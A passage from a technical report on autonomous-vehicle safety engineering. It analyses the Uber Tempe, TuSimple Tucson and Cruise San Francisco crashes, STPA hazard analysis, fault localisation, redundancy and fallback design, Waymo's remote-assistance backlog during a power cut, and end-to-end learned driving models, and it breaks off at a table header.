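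That bug was a fault in one module, and in that scenario it only caused a delay. But even the repaired filter discards some lane changes by nearby vehicles, so it could remove a real cut-in from the planner's input.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its own driving system in a modified Volvo XC90, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk.

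NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software predicted an object's path. Three rules were important:

- The object's class determined its assumed goal. The software generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to travel along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as static.
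- When the class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions in predicting its path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no assumed goal. The software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured velocity, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

It never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Earlier positions | Predicted path and response |
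|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None yet | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (by lidar) | None, because the software considers the object new | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Dropped | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Kept since 4.2 | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Dropped at each change | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
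| 2.6 | Bicycle | Dropped | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Kept since 2.6 | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Dropped | Static and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Dropped | In the car's lane; the car can no longer steer around it, recognises an emergency and begins to suppress action |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | No change of class | Still in the car's lane; suppression ends, and the car sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
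| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | | | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

At 5.2 seconds the software could not determine the object's velocity, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. It did much the same after most changes of class. Even when a class lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow the lane, although the woman was walking across it. At 1.5 seconds it planned to pass on the right, the side she was walking towards.

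A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact could have prevented the crash without an emergency manoeuvre. The car was then about 48 metres from the point of impact. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing at no more than 5 m/s³. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits if the brakes responded at once.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when a situation required braking beyond those limits, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the car braked up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually.

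When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 69 km/h. By the same rough calculation, immediate braking within the limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 49 km/h. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash (20 m/s³), the impact speed would have been about 35 km/h. The suppression probably made the impact worse, but the car was already too close to stop comfortably when it began.

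Besides the clean log, NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance, and motion data from Volvo's own recorders matched Uber's. Sensing still performed poorly in one respect, because the object's class kept changing. Under ISO 21448, this was a performance insufficiency, and it became dangerous when combined with insufficiencies in prediction and emergency braking. Either better classification or a prediction function that tolerated unstable classes would have helped.

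### The operator and the disconnected brakes

The operator was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down from about 6 seconds to about 1 second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

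The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause of Uber's fatal 2018 test-vehicle crash in Tempe, Arizona, was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective supervision of operators. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash and seldom reviewed the videos from the cameras facing operators.

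The car's design made a late response more likely. During the one-second suppression, the software relied on the operator to take over, but the car didn't alert her when that second began, so an operator who wasn't watching wouldn't know she needed to act. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to prevent the crash.

The Volvo came with a separate automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and might have applied the brakes, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said this was because the systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize commands if both systems requested braking. Serban and colleagues proposed priority flags for this kind of conflict. Volvo and Uber avoided it by disabling one of the two braking functions.

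Volvo simulated its system in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these results are optimistic. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, partly supports them. A standard XC90 either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

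After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and it ended the suppression. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking active, after changing its own radar frequency and agreeing on priority rules with Volvo. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. According to NTSB, that software also included other changes, so the simulation does not show which change would have been enough.

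### What an STPA could have listed

*Missing no Interaction*, the Cruising Chauffeur study, offers a useful pattern for writing an unsafe control action. One entry names the controller, the command, the recipient and the dangerous context: the system sends motion control a lane change request while there is no gap in the target lane. The following table applies the pattern to Tempe. (Its entries are illustrations and come from neither the study nor the investigators.)

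| Controller | Unsafe control action | Seconds before impact | Constraint that would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Does not send a slower trajectory while an object of uncertain class moves towards the car's lane | 5.2 to 1.5 | Treat an unknown velocity as a range of possible movements, and slow down if some of them cross the car's path |
| Driving system | Sends a trajectory that passes an object on the side it is moving towards | 1.5 | Use all recorded positions, whatever the class |
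| Driving system | Does not request braking when a collision is imminent | 1.2 to 0.2 | Begin to brake while checking for a false alarm |
| Driving system | Requests only gentle braking when hard braking would reduce the harm | 0.2 | Brake hard even if the collision is unavoidable |
| Driving system | Alerts the operator too late to respond | 0.2 | Sound the alert as soon as the emergency begins |
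| Operator | Does not brake when the car fails to slow for a person in the road | 3.9 to 0 | Monitor the operator's attention, and never rely on the operator alone |
| Uber | Switches off Volvo's emergency braking without an equal replacement | Before the trip | Keep an independent braking function active |

Uber had the information to write several of these entries before the crash, although they are easy to write in hindsight. Its test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and their training covered such encounters. "A pedestrian crosses between junctions" was therefore an obvious context for an analyst to include.

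An analysis that treated the driving system as one box, as Continental's level 0 analysis did, could have found the missing braking. To find the cause, the analysts would have needed a more detailed control structure, with classification and prediction as separate functions. They would also have had to ask what prediction does when an object's class changes.

A Level 5 vehicle does not rely on a human operator, so the designers must assign a vehicle function to handle every case that this design left to a human.

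### A steering command from 2.5 minutes earlier

On 6 April 2022 a truck with TuSimple's driving system swerved left on Interstate 10 in Tucson, crossed a lane and hit a concrete barrier. A safety driver and an engineer were on board, and nobody was injured. According to an internal company document cited in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), someone in the cab had not properly restarted the system before engaging it, and the system carried out a left-turn command from two and a half minutes earlier, which it should have erased. At a steady 65 mph, a truck covers about 2.7 miles (4.4 kilometres) in that time.

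TuSimple described the event differently to the regulator NHTSA. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reproduced its statement in a blog post, *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022). TuSimple said that "human error" led to an attempt to engage the system before its computer had initialised, and that the uninitialised vehicle control unit then turned the steering to the left. The statement does not mention an old command. TuSimple also argued that it did not have to report the crash because the automated driving system had not been operating in the 30 seconds before contact.

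In August, TuSimple's chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, called the cause a "correctable flaw" but still attributed the crash to human error, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) reports that the company had grounded its fleet and added automated checks. TuSimple said the crash was the first road incident it had been responsible for in 7.2 million miles of testing.

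Researchers at Carnegie Mellon told The Wall Street Journal that it was misleading to blame the accident entirely on human error, because the driving system had turned the wheel. They named three common safeguards that would have prevented the crash. A safety driver should not be able to engage a system that isn't working properly. The truck should not respond to commands even a couple of hundredths of a second old. And the system should never allow such a sharp turn at 65 mph.

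The critics have the better argument. People sometimes skip steps, as someone did here, and the design let that omission lead to a swerve at motorway speed. TuSimple's remedy was a check that stops anyone from engaging the system before it is ready. The company later acknowledged that its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible, according to FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash*. The federal truck safety agency closed its investigation without a penalty and NHTSA did not open one, but neither decision establishes the technical cause.

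This case is a less clear example than Tempe of layers working as designed. The steering followed the control unit's command, and the turn may have been correct when the system planned it. But the failure to erase the command could have been a programming error or a missing requirement, and it isn't clear from the public accounts which.

Each safeguard covers a weakness in another:

| Safeguard | Why it would have blocked the swerve | What it can miss |
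|---|---|---|
| Refuse to engage until every unit is ready | The control unit had not initialised | A command that becomes outdated after engagement |
| Erase stored commands at every disengagement | No old command would remain | A message delayed on its way to the steering |
| Reject commands above a maximum age | The command was 150 seconds old | A new command that is wrong, or clocks that disagree |
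| Limit steering according to speed | The turn was too sharp for 65 mph | An outdated command for a gentle bend |

The steering limit at each speed follows from the formula for sideways acceleration, v²κ, where v is speed and κ is the curvature of the path. At 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, an illustrative limit of 3 m/s² rules out bends with a radius under about 280 metres. A turn into a side street with a 15-metre radius would require 56 m/s², so almost any limit would reject it. An old command for a 900-metre bend requires only 0.9 m/s², so it would pass, and only a check on the command's age would stop it. On a straight road, that command would move the truck nearly 2 metres sideways in two seconds, enough to enter the next lane.

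The steering controller, or another unit that is already running, should perform these checks, because engineers can't rely on an uninitialised computer to check its own output. Continental's trajectory format includes a timestamp for every point, but the timestamps protect the vehicle only if motion control compares them with a reliable clock.

The safety driver in Tucson tried to steer back but could not prevent the impact. Koopman judged that the driver had reacted about as quickly as anyone could hope, and noted a pickup in the adjacent lane that the truck might have hit. At Level 5 there is no driver to intervene, so the checks would have to stop the command before it reached the wheels.

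### Interactions without malfunctions in Cruising Chauffeur

Continental and the University of Stuttgart looked for failures of this kind before any crash. *Missing no Interaction* covers only the lane-changing function of Cruising Chauffeur, a Level 4 motorway system. The researchers were mainly interested in how the system interacts with its driver, other road users and the environment, so the study covers more than the links between layers.

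One study used STPA to identify 12 hazards and 14 unsafe control actions, and to derive 41 safety requirements. Three of the six lane-change requirements that a safety expert had found by brainstorming matched an STPA requirement.

| Requirement, paraphrased | Found by brainstorming | Found by STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Do not change lanes while handing control to the driver | Yes | No |
| Watch for motorcycles riding between the lanes | Yes | No |
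| Do not block the corridor that drivers form for emergency vehicles | Yes | Only as a general rule against lane changes that traffic or road conditions forbid |
| Do not lose track of other road users during a lane change | No | Yes |

The handover requirement can lead to an interaction failure. The lane change and the handover may each work correctly, but together they give the driver control halfway between lanes. This failure can't occur at Level 5, but the motorcycle and emergency corridor failures still can.

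The requirement to track other road users may also involve a link between layers. The researchers suggest that the car's sideways or turning movement could disturb its sensors. If so, a correctly planned and executed manoeuvre would make sensing worse just when the car most needs it. Testing the sensors only while the car drives straight ahead would not reveal this.

The totals of 41 and six do not measure which method is better. Many of the STPA requirements, including the great majority at the most detailed level of the analysis, concerned malfunctions or ordinary driving functions. The STPA analysis also covered only two traffic situations, whereas the expert typically imagined a different one for each requirement. The researchers conclude that STPA could benefit from more traffic situations, which seems right, since neither of the two already covered involved a motorcycle between lanes.

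They also found many STPA requirements too abstract. A developer who reads that lane changes must respect traffic conditions may never think of an emergency corridor, and may build a system that can't handle one. STPA also required lane markings to be visible and in good condition, which no carmaker can ensure, but discussing this requirement led the team to write one the car can follow. The car must not change lanes if the marking it would cross is temporarily undetected, because it might be a solid line.

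### Which module is to blame?

After a crash, engineers usually want to know which module to repair, but different causes can look the same from outside. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) gives the example of a car that fails to stop and hits another. The perception module may have failed to detect the other car, or a misconfigured control module may not have sent the signal to brake. Current tools for identifying the faulty module look for the single most likely cause.

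An engineer who defines the faulty module as the one whose repair would have prevented the crash could name several in the Tempe case. A more stable classifier, a prediction function that kept its history, an assumption that the pedestrian's goal was to cross the road, or Volvo's emergency braking might each have prevented it.

Zheng and colleagues built a tool that locates faults in Apollo from a recording of a failed simulated drive. It uses language models to propose a faulty module, tests each proposal against the recorded messages, and then searches that module's code. The tool named the right module for eight of nine real historical bugs, but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52 to nearly 100 per cent. When the researchers removed the step that reconstructs and describes the traffic scene, leaving only numerical logs, the tool named the right module for only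 three of the nine.

In most of its mistakes, on these bugs and on 63 artificial ones, the tool picked a module next to the faulty one. These mistakes often occurred when an upstream fault first became visible in planning or control. A simpler method that attributes the fault to any module with abnormal output did worse, because a working module can produce abnormal output from bad input.

The benchmark also favours blaming one module. The researchers made each test case by putting a faulty function into a version of Apollo that otherwise passed the test, so there was always one to find. They acknowledge that the tool assumes one dominant faulty module and may oversimplify failures that involve several. The benchmark has no cases with faults in perception, and none in which more than five seconds passed between the faulty behaviour and the failure, whereas the TuSimple command was 150 seconds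 old.

Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) worked with Volvo Autonomous Solutions on driverless haulage trucks. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, they note that a problem that appears in the driving software may come from upstream sensors, delays between modules, wrong configuration values or outside services. The first report of an incident may also suggest the wrong cause, or give a time several minutes after the fault began.

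One system gives the same evidence to several language-model analysts, each using a different method, such as fault trees or tracing calls through the code. In a test on 12 past incidents with known fixes, its top three explanations included the faulty file in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single analyst using the same model and tools. With only 12 incidents, that difference is weak evidence that using several analysts helps.

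One of the two human experts accepted at least one of the three leading explanations in nine cases, and the other in only four, so they disagreed on at least five of the 12 incidents. In three cases the system found the right code but neither expert accepted its explanation. Finding where engineers made a repair is evidently easier than agreeing on why the vehicle failed. Seegers and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 221 bugs in robotics software, which found that failures often involve several components even when the repair changes only one file.

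The system also produced a timeline of messages, state changes and unusual signals across all the truck's subsystems. In eight cases, both experts judged that the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area, including two in which neither accepted any of the explanations. For failures between layers, the timeline may be more useful than the name of a module, because it lets engineers compare what one layer sent with how the next one used it.

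## What happens after a failure when there is no driver?

When a sensor, computer or brake fails in an ordinary car, the driver notices, drives on carefully and finds somewhere to stop. A Level 5 vehicle has to detect the fault itself, drive on with reduced ability, and then manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition. The safety of the stop depends on where the vehicle makes it, and the fault may have damaged the information the vehicle needs to choose that place.

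### Detecting the fault and driving on

Suppose the main computer of a Level 5 car stops working at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). In this invented case, the sequence might run as follows:

1. A backup computer expects a "heartbeat" message from the main one every 0.1 seconds. After three missing messages it takes over, which needs another 0.1 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds the car travels 12 metres on its last valid trajectory.
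2. The backup runs a simpler planner, so the car slows to 20 m/s, stops overtaking and works its way to the slow lane.
3. The car pulls onto the hard shoulder, stops, turns on its hazard flashers and calls for help.

A heartbeat shows only that a program is running. *HALO* (Harder, Kulkarni and Behl, 2025) describes a wider set of monitors for a driverless race car that can reach 175 mph. The monitors look for programs that have stopped, data that are missing or bad, and unsafe behaviour by software that seems healthy. The system then switches to a more reliable data source, blocks the unsafe action or stops the car. Stopping is easier to justify on a racetrack, where race control can slow the other cars with a yellow flag.

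Degraded driving should also be brief, because the car may already be using its last backup. If that backup is a computer that fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails is about 3 in a million during a two-minute drive to an exit and about 100 in a million during an hour's drive to finish the trip.

### Where a stop is dangerous

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a stopped vehicle can meet SAE's definition of a "minimal risk condition" even if the remaining risk is not the lowest possible. For example, a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway might qualify.

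A driver who approaches the stopped car at 30 m/s (108 km/h), takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the car until it is 90 metres away, the driver hits it at about 68 km/h.

Braking can be the worst response to a fault on a level crossing. A train travelling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 1.4 kilometres to stop. A car that loses drive as it enters the crossing might have to travel 17 metres to clear the tracks. If rolling resistance slows it by 0.15 m/s², it can coast about 200 metres from 8 m/s but only 13 metres from 2 m/s. At the higher speed, the car clears the tracks as long as its fallback doesn't brake, but at the lower speed it stops on them.

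The right response to a failure depends on the fault as well as the place. A tunnel may have no shoulder and no satellite or mobile signal, and smoke can make it hard to escape on foot. If the exit is 3 kilometres away, a car limited to 10 m/s has to keep driving for five minutes to reach it. But if the fault is a battery fire, that may be too long, and the car should stop at an emergency bay so that its passengers can get out.

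A Level 5 developer can't exclude any of these places, and a fault can occur anywhere in them. The vehicle therefore needs enough working equipment after any reasonably likely fault to get out of whichever one it is in.

International rules on this point are at an early stage. The UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation 185, on automated driving systems, in June 2026, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026). SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April comment on the draft's reporting rules, noted that manufacturers had to report a vehicle's failure to reach a minimal risk condition, but not a stop in an "unsafe stop location", a term the draft did not define. This item also did not cover conflicts with other road users on the way to the stop. The comment uses the newer term "mitigated risk condition", which doesn't suggest that the remaining risk is minimal.

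### Which faults allow the car to drive on

In a November 2026 study, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, modelled how much spare hardware a Level 4 car needs. Their model car has eight sensors, two computers, two networks, two power supplies and four steering and braking actuators, and drives in six urban conditions that include rain and fog. They sorted faults into 11 categories and gave each a response:

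| Response | Fault categories |
|---|---|
| Degraded driving | Camera failure; lidar failure; radar failure; misaligned sensor; dirty sensor; loss of a computer; loss of a network path; loss of a power path |
| Stop only | Excessive network delay; steering actuator failure; braking actuator failure |

These responses are assumptions of the model, not results, but they are reasonable for city streets. A car that loses one camera can still steer and brake, whereas late messages can disturb every function at once, and a second steering failure could leave the car unable to steer.

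A car needs less from its perception and control functions to stop than to continue driving in a degraded mode. In the model, perception must keep 70 per cent of its reference performance for degraded driving and 50 per cent for a stop. Control must keep 90 per cent for degraded driving and 80 per cent for a stop. The functions that manage the fallback must keep 100 per cent in both cases.

The model combines sensors with this formula:

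combined score = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)

Each q is one sensor's usefulness for a task in given conditions, from 0 to 1. In the study, the values for measuring another vehicle's speed in fog are 0.18 for a camera, 0.33 for a lidar and 0.90 for a radar. As a simplified example, a car with one of each scores 1 − 0.82 × 0.67 × 0.10, or about 0.95. Losing the lidar lowers the score to 0.92, which is 97 per cent of normal. Losing the radar instead lowers it to 0.45, or 48 per cent of normal, so the car is not allowed to keep driving and falls just short of the level required for a controlled stop.

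The model car met every requirement when Ferreira and Fallahi checked it as a whole, but it failed in six cases when they checked the front, rear, left and right separately. The largest shortfall was in measuring speeds ahead in fog after the radars had failed. They then tried all 32 combinations of responses to the five kinds of sensor fault, with the car either stopping or continuing in a degraded mode after each kind. Only four combinations made the car acceptable. The one with the fewest changes required the car to stop after a camera, lidar or radar failure.

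Among the acceptable designs, the rear camera was the only part that could simply be removed to save money. The best design transferred part of the rear lidar's work to the front lidar, removed the rear lidar, and cut the modelled lifetime cost by 5.55 per cent.

All the inputs are synthetic, as the study acknowledges, so the saving doesn't apply to any real car. The finding that the hardware a car needs depends on its planned response is more informative, since a car that stops after a sensor fault needs less equipment than one that keeps driving. But the cost model leaves out towing and interrupted trips, which makes stopping look cheaper than it is. It also assigns each fault the same response wherever it occurs. At Level 5, a car whose radar fails in a foggy tunnel needs to keep driving in a degraded mode, which it could not do with only enough equipment to stop.

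### Duplicate channels, checkers and separate fallbacks

A "channel" here means the computers and software that turn sensor data into commands. Engineers can duplicate the main channel so a second one continues when the first fails. They can add a checker, usually a simpler unit, that tests the main channel's output and blocks anything unsafe. Or they can build a separate fallback channel, with its own sensors and power supply, used only to bring the car to a safe stop.

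*SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) presents a tool that chooses among such patterns for embedded computers. Its catalogue separates random hardware faults, such as a dead processor, from systematic faults, such as an error introduced by the compiler for one type of processor. The table paraphrases six of the catalogue's patterns and adds examples of what each can miss.

| Pattern | What it catches | What it can miss | After the fault |
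|---|---|---|---|
| Checker on the main channel's processor | Implausible output from a software error | Failure of the processor, which stops both | No second channel can drive |
| Strictly developed checker on separate hardware | Implausible output, including output from a failing processor | Output that is plausible but wrong | Output stops |
| Two channels that must agree | Any fault that makes them differ | An error that both share | Output stops |
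| Main channel with a standby | A main channel that stops | A main channel that keeps running and sends bad commands | The standby continues |
| Two pairs, each with channels that must agree | A hardware fault in either pair | A systematic error in all four channels | The second pair continues |
| Three different versions with a vote | A fault in any one version | The same error in two versions, or a broken voter | The majority continues |

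Stopping the output makes many machines safe, but not a car travelling at 30 m/s. If two channels disagree, the car can detect a fault but cannot identify which channel is right, so a car with only those two channels loses the use of both. To be fail-operational, meaning able to keep operating after a fault, it needs a second pair of channels, a third version or a separate fallback. The catalogue allows a main channel with a simple standby only at the lowest integrity level or where there is no safety requirement, so this design is not suitable for emergency braking.

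The checker is attractive for automated driving because engineers can develop the main channel less strictly if they develop the checker strictly. They can't prove that a large neural network will always plan safely, but a small program can check each trajectory for following distance and steering limits. However, if the checker uses the same environment model as the planner, it will approve a path through a pedestrian missing from that model. It needs its own sensor data to catch that error.

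None of these patterns is a complete fallback channel for a vehicle. Processors on the same card share power and a clock, so the tool can place two processors on different cards. A vehicle's designers have to extend that separation to sensors, wiring and actuators. They also have to add a selector, which can fail too, to determine which channel controls the car. A fallback with one forward camera and one radar is cheaper than a second complete system, but if it can only brake in its lane, it is suitable for a city street but not for a level crossing.

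Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki tested rules that fix the pattern first and then place the software on processors. Across nine benchmark designs, they found no rule that always worked and never cost more than choosing both together. The tool also writes a safety argument for each design. Automated checks supported 49 to 62 per cent of the arguments' lowest-level claims, and engineers have to support the rest by other means. The tool is for embedded systems in general, so the percentages may differ for a vehicle.

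It also excludes design errors that reappear in every version of the software. If a specification omits the rule about stopped school buses, planners written from it by three different teams will all drive past the bus, and voting among them will not catch the error.

### Keeping an alternative ready

Spare equipment is of little use if the car has already reached a position with no safe way out. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a January 2026 review (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026), divides the methods for avoiding this into reactive and proactive ones. A reactive method applies a prepared response once the car has detected or reliably inferred an event. A proactive method plans for several possible futures at once. The plans share a first stretch, the "trunk", where the commands must be the same because the car can't yet tell which future applies. They branch at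 the time when it should know.

In the earlier example of a pedestrian behind a parked van, the car needed about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h with a half-second delay. If the van hides the pedestrian until the car is 15 metres away, a planner that only reacts to what it detects cannot stop the car in time. A proactive planner slows to 41 km/h before reaching the van, so the car can stop within 15 metres if someone steps out. Slowing down adds little time to the trip.

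The review finds that researchers mostly use reactive methods for faults inside the vehicle, and increasingly use proactive ones for the behaviour of other road users. Reacting makes sense for a failed camera, which the car can usually detect directly. At Level 5, though, the planner should include a possible fault among the outcomes it plans for before the car enters a tunnel or a level crossing. For example, the car could wait until there is room beyond the tracks, then cross fast enough to coast clear if the drive fails.

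Reactive methods are also only as reliable as the inferences behind them, as Zheng and colleagues note. In their example, a planner might treat another car's cut-in as certain once its probability exceeds 95 per cent. At 95 per cent, even a perfectly calibrated estimate would be wrong in one case out of 20.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Level 4 robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Koopman reconstructs the sequence of events from Exponent's redacted report and a law firm's report on Cruise's conduct.

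| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 6.6 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
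| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, and the car slows |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), and she suffered serious injuries.

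Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to NHTSA, explains the second movement. After a collision, the software determined whether to pull out of traffic or stay put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It classified this impact as a side collision and therefore selected pulling over. Cruise later gave a map error as a contributing factor, since the software didn't recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

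The fallback worked as designed, but it relied on an incorrect model of what had happened. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian at the moment of impact. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software neither classified nor tracked them after the collision. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so the case belongs under ISO 21448.

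Duplicate computers running the same software would probably have produced the same decision to pull over, and a checker using the same environment model could have classified the path as clear. A monitor of the car's motion detected the wheel slip and cut the manoeuvre short. Without the monitor, the car might have dragged the trapped woman for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The monitor helped because it did not depend on the environment model, although it also did not identify her.

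Cruise called the first impact unavoidable. Exponent's analysis, as Koopman cites it, found that the car would have avoided the impact if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needed about 4.2 of the 6.6 metres available to stop, which left just under 0.3 seconds for any delay. A computer might have reacted within that time, though a human driver could hardly have done so.

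The recall covered 950 vehicles. Cruise updated the collision detection software and reported that the new version would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that the old version could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Besides better classification, Koopman recommends that after a collision a car should locate every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, and wait briefly for remote staff before it moves. The car in this collision started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, before anyone could have looked. He suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged this design.

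Staying put is the better default after a collision on a city street, where the traffic behind is slow. But a Level 5 car can't always stay put, because a collision can also leave it on a railway line or in a fast lane. It therefore needs sensors that can detect anyone under or against it before it moves, and a way to call for help while it checks.

### When the car asks a person for help

SAE distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives the vehicle information or advice, from remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes from a distance. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) says Waymo's "fleet response" staff answer queries from the vehicle. They can reasonably decide whether a road is closed or whether to go around a parked lorry, because the car can wait for the answer, but a decision to brake for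 a pedestrian would come too late. Staff can also be wrong, as when an assistant misidentified a school bus's signals in Austin.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a power cut on 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came faster than staff could answer them, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and had its cars pull over and park.

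Such a queue can build up quickly. Suppose a fleet of 600 cars has 20 assistants who each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If requests come in faster than that, the queue grows. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the rate of new requests falls as the queue grows, until it matches the rate of answers.

| Situation | Cars waiting at any time | Wait for each answer |
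|---|---|---|
| Normal day, one request per hour of driving | About 5 | Half a minute |
| Power cut, one request per 5 minutes of driving | 400 | 10 minutes |
| Power cut, twice as many assistants | 200 | 2.5 minutes |
| Power cut, one request per 20 minutes of driving | About 15 | About half a minute |

In this example, reducing the number of requests helps far more than doubling the staff. Waymo took a similar approach when it began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. However, fewer confirmations give people fewer chances to catch a mistake.

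Fortune (2025) quotes Koopman as calling the event an "operational management failure" and not an apparent failure of the cars' software. That fits Waymo's account of a backlog, but public information does not rule out other causes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculates that the cars may have lost contact with their assistants or may have rejected all their suggestions, neither of which Waymo's account mentions.

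Smith also considers how to classify a vehicle that is waiting for an answer from the assistant. It is at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he says Level 3 is arguably the better label. He has a good point, because a vehicle that needs an answer to get out of the way relies on the assistant as its fallback.

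Because the link can fail, a Level 5 vehicle can use remote assistance to save time but can't depend on it for safety. It needs a default action for every request it might send. For example, if nobody answers within a set time at a dark junction, it could proceed when the way is clear, or turn back. It also has to understand people directing traffic by hand, as police did during the power cut. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because of how they handle manually controlled junctions.

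Waiting also uses energy. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo robotaxis ran out of charge in holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. A car with an empty battery can't pull over even if every sensor and computer works, so the planner has to reserve enough charge to pull over and begin doing so before that charge runs out.

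## Do the three layers still matter when one learned model drives?

A car still has to sense, plan and act when a neural network drives it. But the network may have no point between sensing and planning where engineers can inspect the data, and most of the analyses described so far depend on such points. How much of that analysis still applies depends on how developers build the network and which checks they put around it.

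### One network, or several parts trained together

*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monolithic from modular end-to-end models. A monolithic model is a single network that turns sensor data into actuator commands. A modular model has separate parts for functions such as perception, prediction and planning, with explicit interfaces between them, but its developers train the parts together.

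In both designs, the training software compares the model's output with a desired one, such as the path a good driver took. It then uses back-propagation, working backwards through the network to calculate how much each numerical setting contributed to the error, and adjusts the settings slightly. In a modular model these corrections cross the interfaces, so a planning error can change the perception part. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy and not an architecture. An analyst therefore can't tell from the label alone which parts there are to inspect.

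Actuation changes least. If the model outputs a trajectory, a conventional motion controller can still follow it. If the model outputs steering and braking commands, it also replaces that controller, but a steering motor can still jam and two brake systems can still share a power supply.

### What companies use

None of these systems is Level 5.

| System | Status in late 2026 | Learned design | Separate checks |
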